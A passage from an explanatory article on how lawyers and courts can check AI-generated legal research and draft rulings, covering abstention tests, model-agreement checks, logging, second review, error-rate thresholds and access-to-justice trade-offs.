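Finding omissions is harder. According to Williams, a New York judge considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions from the state's appeals courts. New York City's bar association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own. This is sound advice for a high-stakes matter, even though the extra research takes up much of the time AI saves.

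A model can still help with this step. Schlegel suggests asking it for the best argument on each side and for facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. The answers may point to gaps, but they can't replace a separate search, because the model could overlook the same case twice.

### Tools that can decline to answer

A research tool would be safer if it declined to answer when it found no authority for a claim. Demir designed *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 test of court holdings, to measure whether models do this. In 31% of the questions, the right holding was missing from the choices, so the correct answer was "none of these".

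Decision models give a probability for each option, so a user can set them to decline whenever the probability of "none of these" passes a chosen level. But more caution also means declining more questions that have a right answer. Jev, the most cautious of these models, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions with no right answer and declined 26.2% of the questions that had one. Perplexity's pplx-decider picked a wrong holding in 56.5% of the questions with no right answer but declined only 1.8% of the questions that had one.

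Demir then combined two models. The software accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other questions to a person. The table gives the results for 3,720 questions. A review counts as unnecessary if the system sent a question to a person, or answered "none", when the right holding was on the list.

| Result | Gemini alone | Gemini with agreement check |
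|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second model halved the wrong citations and added only about 1% to the computing cost. To decide whether the extra reviews are worth it, Demir uses a simple score, in which lower is better and k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review:

**Score = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews**

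If the two are equally bad (k = 1), Gemini alone does slightly better than the agreement check, at 21.4 compared with 22.1 (lower is better). If a wrong citation is five times as bad (k = 5), the agreement check does much better, at 59.7 compared with 95.0. The methods break even when k is about 1.1, and a wrong citation in a court filing is surely worse than that. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

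The test uses an artificial share of questions with no right answer, and it covers only one kind of missing authority. A model could pass it and still cite a case that a later court had overruled, or one from the wrong state. The test also starts from a list of candidates, which a lawyer doing research doesn't have.

Demir still expects lawyers to read everything they cite, so in a high-stakes matter, checking whether the models agree won't reduce how much the lawyer reads. But disagreement can show which citations to read first.

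### Logs, second readers and when to stop

Kerala's courts must keep a detailed record of every use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified its output, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. New York's courts keep the prompts of judges and staff as records that auditors can examine, Williams reports. A useful log would also include the model's version, the reviewer's first view and any errors found, so that someone could reconstruct what went wrong. However, an entry marked "verified" is weak evidence of careful checking.

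Keeping a log leaves open who should see it. Some judges make lawyers disclose AI use, but the Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that courts should not require it, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. The case for disclosure by judges is stronger, since the parties can't correct a summary they never see. Arbel's proposal is a good model here because it gives the parties something specific to challenge.

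The best evidence on the seventh step is discouraging. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, sent a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff attorneys. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality review of mass adjudication* analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The researchers doubted that the programme could fix the board's longstanding problems, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The GAO (2023), the US government's audit office, later found that the board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

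Reviewing only a sample leaves most clients unprotected, so in a high-stakes matter the second reviewer should read everything. They should read the case file before the model's draft to avoid repeating the first reviewer's mistakes.

Kerala's policy requires people to report errors in approved tools' output, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC bars district judiciary from using AI in decision-making, legal reasoning* (2025). A firm also needs to decide in advance how many errors are too many. Suppose it expects at most 2% of a tool's memos to contain a serious error. If that were true, three or more memos in a run of 30 would contain one only about 2% of the time. Three such memos in 30 would therefore be a good reason to stop using the tool for memos and investigate. One invented witness in a criminal case should probably be enough, because the harm could be so great. The count should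 start again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### A research memo for an appeal

Suppose a woman is serving eight years for fraud. Police searched her phone without a warrant, and the trial judge let the jury see messages from it. Her lawyer wants a memo on whether the appeal court is likely to rule that the jury should not have seen them.

A lawyer preparing an appeal can read every case cited in a model's memo but can't easily tell which cases are missing. The lawyer can fix mistakes until the brief is filed, but after that, appeal courts often refuse to hear arguments that the opening brief left out. The lawyer therefore lets the model find and summarise cases, but not choose which arguments to make or estimate their chances of success.

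The lawyer spends an hour reading the statute and the leading cases before opening the memo. The lawyer writes in a note that the search was unlawful unless the client consented, and that clear evidence of consent would change this view.

The memo cites ten cases. One doesn't exist. Another is real, but the memo leaves out that the court upheld the search. The lawyer keeps that case on the list because it hurts the client's argument and the duty of candour may require disclosing it.

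The lawyer then searches a legal database without the model and finds 12 relevant cases, six of which are among the memo's nine real ones. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be:

**12 × 9 ÷ 6 = 18 relevant cases**

The lawyer has found 15 so far, so about three may be missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both searches are more likely to find famous cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. It would be sensible to keep looking, starting with recent decisions that cite the leading cases.

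The log records the prompts, the model's version and who opened each case. The lawyer tells the court about the AI use if the court's rules require it, but may not have to hand over the prompts. Williams mentions a New York decision that gave a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation. A second lawyer reads the testimony about consent and the main cases before reading the memo. The firm adds the invented case to its error record, where it counts toward the limit for stopping.

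### A draft ruling on detention

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to keep a man accused of burglary in jail until trial. The prosecutor argues that the man will flee, because he missed a court date two years ago. The man's lawyer has a letter showing that the court sent the notice for that date to his old address.

A higher court could reverse a detention order, but it couldn't give the defendant back the weeks spent in jail, and it might not be able to restore a lost job. The decision also depends heavily on discretion. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts rules out automating it. Schlegel's order of work would allow a model to draft the ruling once the judge has decided, but he suggests that trial judges start with routine motions, and the consequences of jailing someone are not routine.

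If the judge does use a model, it can prepare a timeline and list the factors the statute requires, but it must not rate the man's risk, assess anyone's credibility or recommend an outcome. A decision model is no safer for those judgments, even if it is useful for checking citations. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a shoplifting case preceded by the total from a roll of two dice. The number was clearly irrelevant, but Jev's sentencing judgments still leaned in the same direction as people's do in similar experiments.

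The judge reads the papers, hears both sides and writes down a decision with reasons before seeing any draft. For example, the judge might decide to detain a man because he has no fixed address, and note that a confirmed place to stay would change the decision. The model then drafts a ruling from those reasons.

The judge or a clerk compares every factual statement in the draft with the file. The draft says that the defendant "repeatedly failed to appear", but the record shows only one missed date. If nobody removed that phrase, it could be repeated at later hearings. The draft also leaves out the letter about the old address and never considers electronic monitoring. Its citations are all accurate, so a citation check alone would have missed all three problems.

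The judge tells both sides what the model did, so the defence can check the ruling for errors that came from the draft. A second clerk also reads the full ruling. Nobody can publish it until the judge approves the final version. This safeguard would have stopped both faulty federal orders of 2025. If an error still gets through, the court corrects the ruling and reconsiders the detention the same day.

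By this point the model has saved little time, because the judge has already written the reasons. It might help more by checking the judge's own draft for omitted statutory factors or defence arguments, such as the letter about the old address.

### Does review become a rubber stamp?

A protocol can fail if reviewers tick every box without thinking, and the public may not notice. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, but among Black liberals it only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

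Courts and firms therefore can't use public confidence as evidence that their review works. The share of drafts that reviewers accept is also ambiguous. Williams points out that a high rate may mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. One way to tell which is to plant known errors in practice files. If a reviewer accepts 97% of real drafts but catches only 12 of 20 planted errors, the high acceptance rate is not reassuring. Catching 19 would give much better grounds for confidence.

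Planted errors would also supply some of the evidence that Williams wants, since they measure how easily reviewers detect each kind of mistake. But reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and an office that planted only fake citations would not learn how well they catch omissions. If reviewers do badly even with more time and fewer files, the office should stop using the model for that task.

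### What can a small practice afford?

A lawyer who works alone has no colleague to do a second check. Legal aid organisations are in a similar position, and Williams objects to guidance in New York under which they should measure their own error rates, because they are among the least able to do so. Larger bodies could take over some of this work. *From Guardrails to Toolkit* (O'Malley, 2026) describes model AI policies that a committee of Indiana's supreme court has written for the state's trial courts. Shared policies save drafting time, but a lawyer can't learn from them how often a tool fails.

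Law practices would learn more about a tool's error rate if they shared their error records. A lawyer who checks 20 outputs and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident only that the serious error rate is below about 14%. If 50 small practices each checked 20 outputs and none found a serious error, their pooled results would lower that limit to about 0.3%. The practices would have to use the same version of the same tool for similar tasks, and a bar association would be well placed to coordinate them.

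Some technical checks are also cheap. In Demir's test, pplx-decider cost just over a cent per 1,000 questions. Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's answers in about 90 minutes on one workstation. A firm could run such a model without sending client files to a vendor. It performed about as well as Jev, so it too picked a wrong holding in 31.2% of the questions that had no correct answer. Most small practices would need technical help to set it up.

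Reading the cases and searching for omissions are the expensive parts of review. A lawyer who can't afford them in a high-stakes matter can still use a model for smaller tasks that are easy to check, such as indexing exhibits, and do the research without it. Two lawyers who work alone could also review each other's high-stakes work, with their clients' consent.

### People who are waiting or have no lawyer

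Caution about using models can also harm people. Low-income Americans get no help or not enough with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to figures Williams cites. For many of them a model is the only help available, so comparing it with a careful lawyer is unrealistic. Someone with two days to answer an eviction notice may be better off with an imperfect draft than with none.

A tenant who uses a model to draft an answer is unlikely to catch its mistakes, so someone else has to review the draft. A legal aid office might not have time to write a full answer for everyone, but a staff member could spend ten minutes checking the deadline, the court and the main defence in a tenant's draft. This would miss some errors, but it would catch several of those most likely to lead to eviction.

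Delay in court causes similar harm. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools increased case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%. That figure doesn't show how many of the extra decisions were right, but people waiting for a hearing have good reason to want faster decisions. If a judge has 12 detention hearings in a day and a review protocol adds 15 minutes to each, the extra three hours could leave someone in jail overnight waiting to be heard.

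A court can reduce this conflict by using models for tasks that support the decision, such as scheduling, preparing transcripts and finding missing documents. It can also match the amount of review to the harm an error would cause. Suppose a model searches jail records for people whose release date has passed. A false alarm takes a clerk a few minutes to check, while a correct alert could free someone that day. The court could act on an alert after one quick check of the file, as long as it doesn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that someone is lawfully detained.
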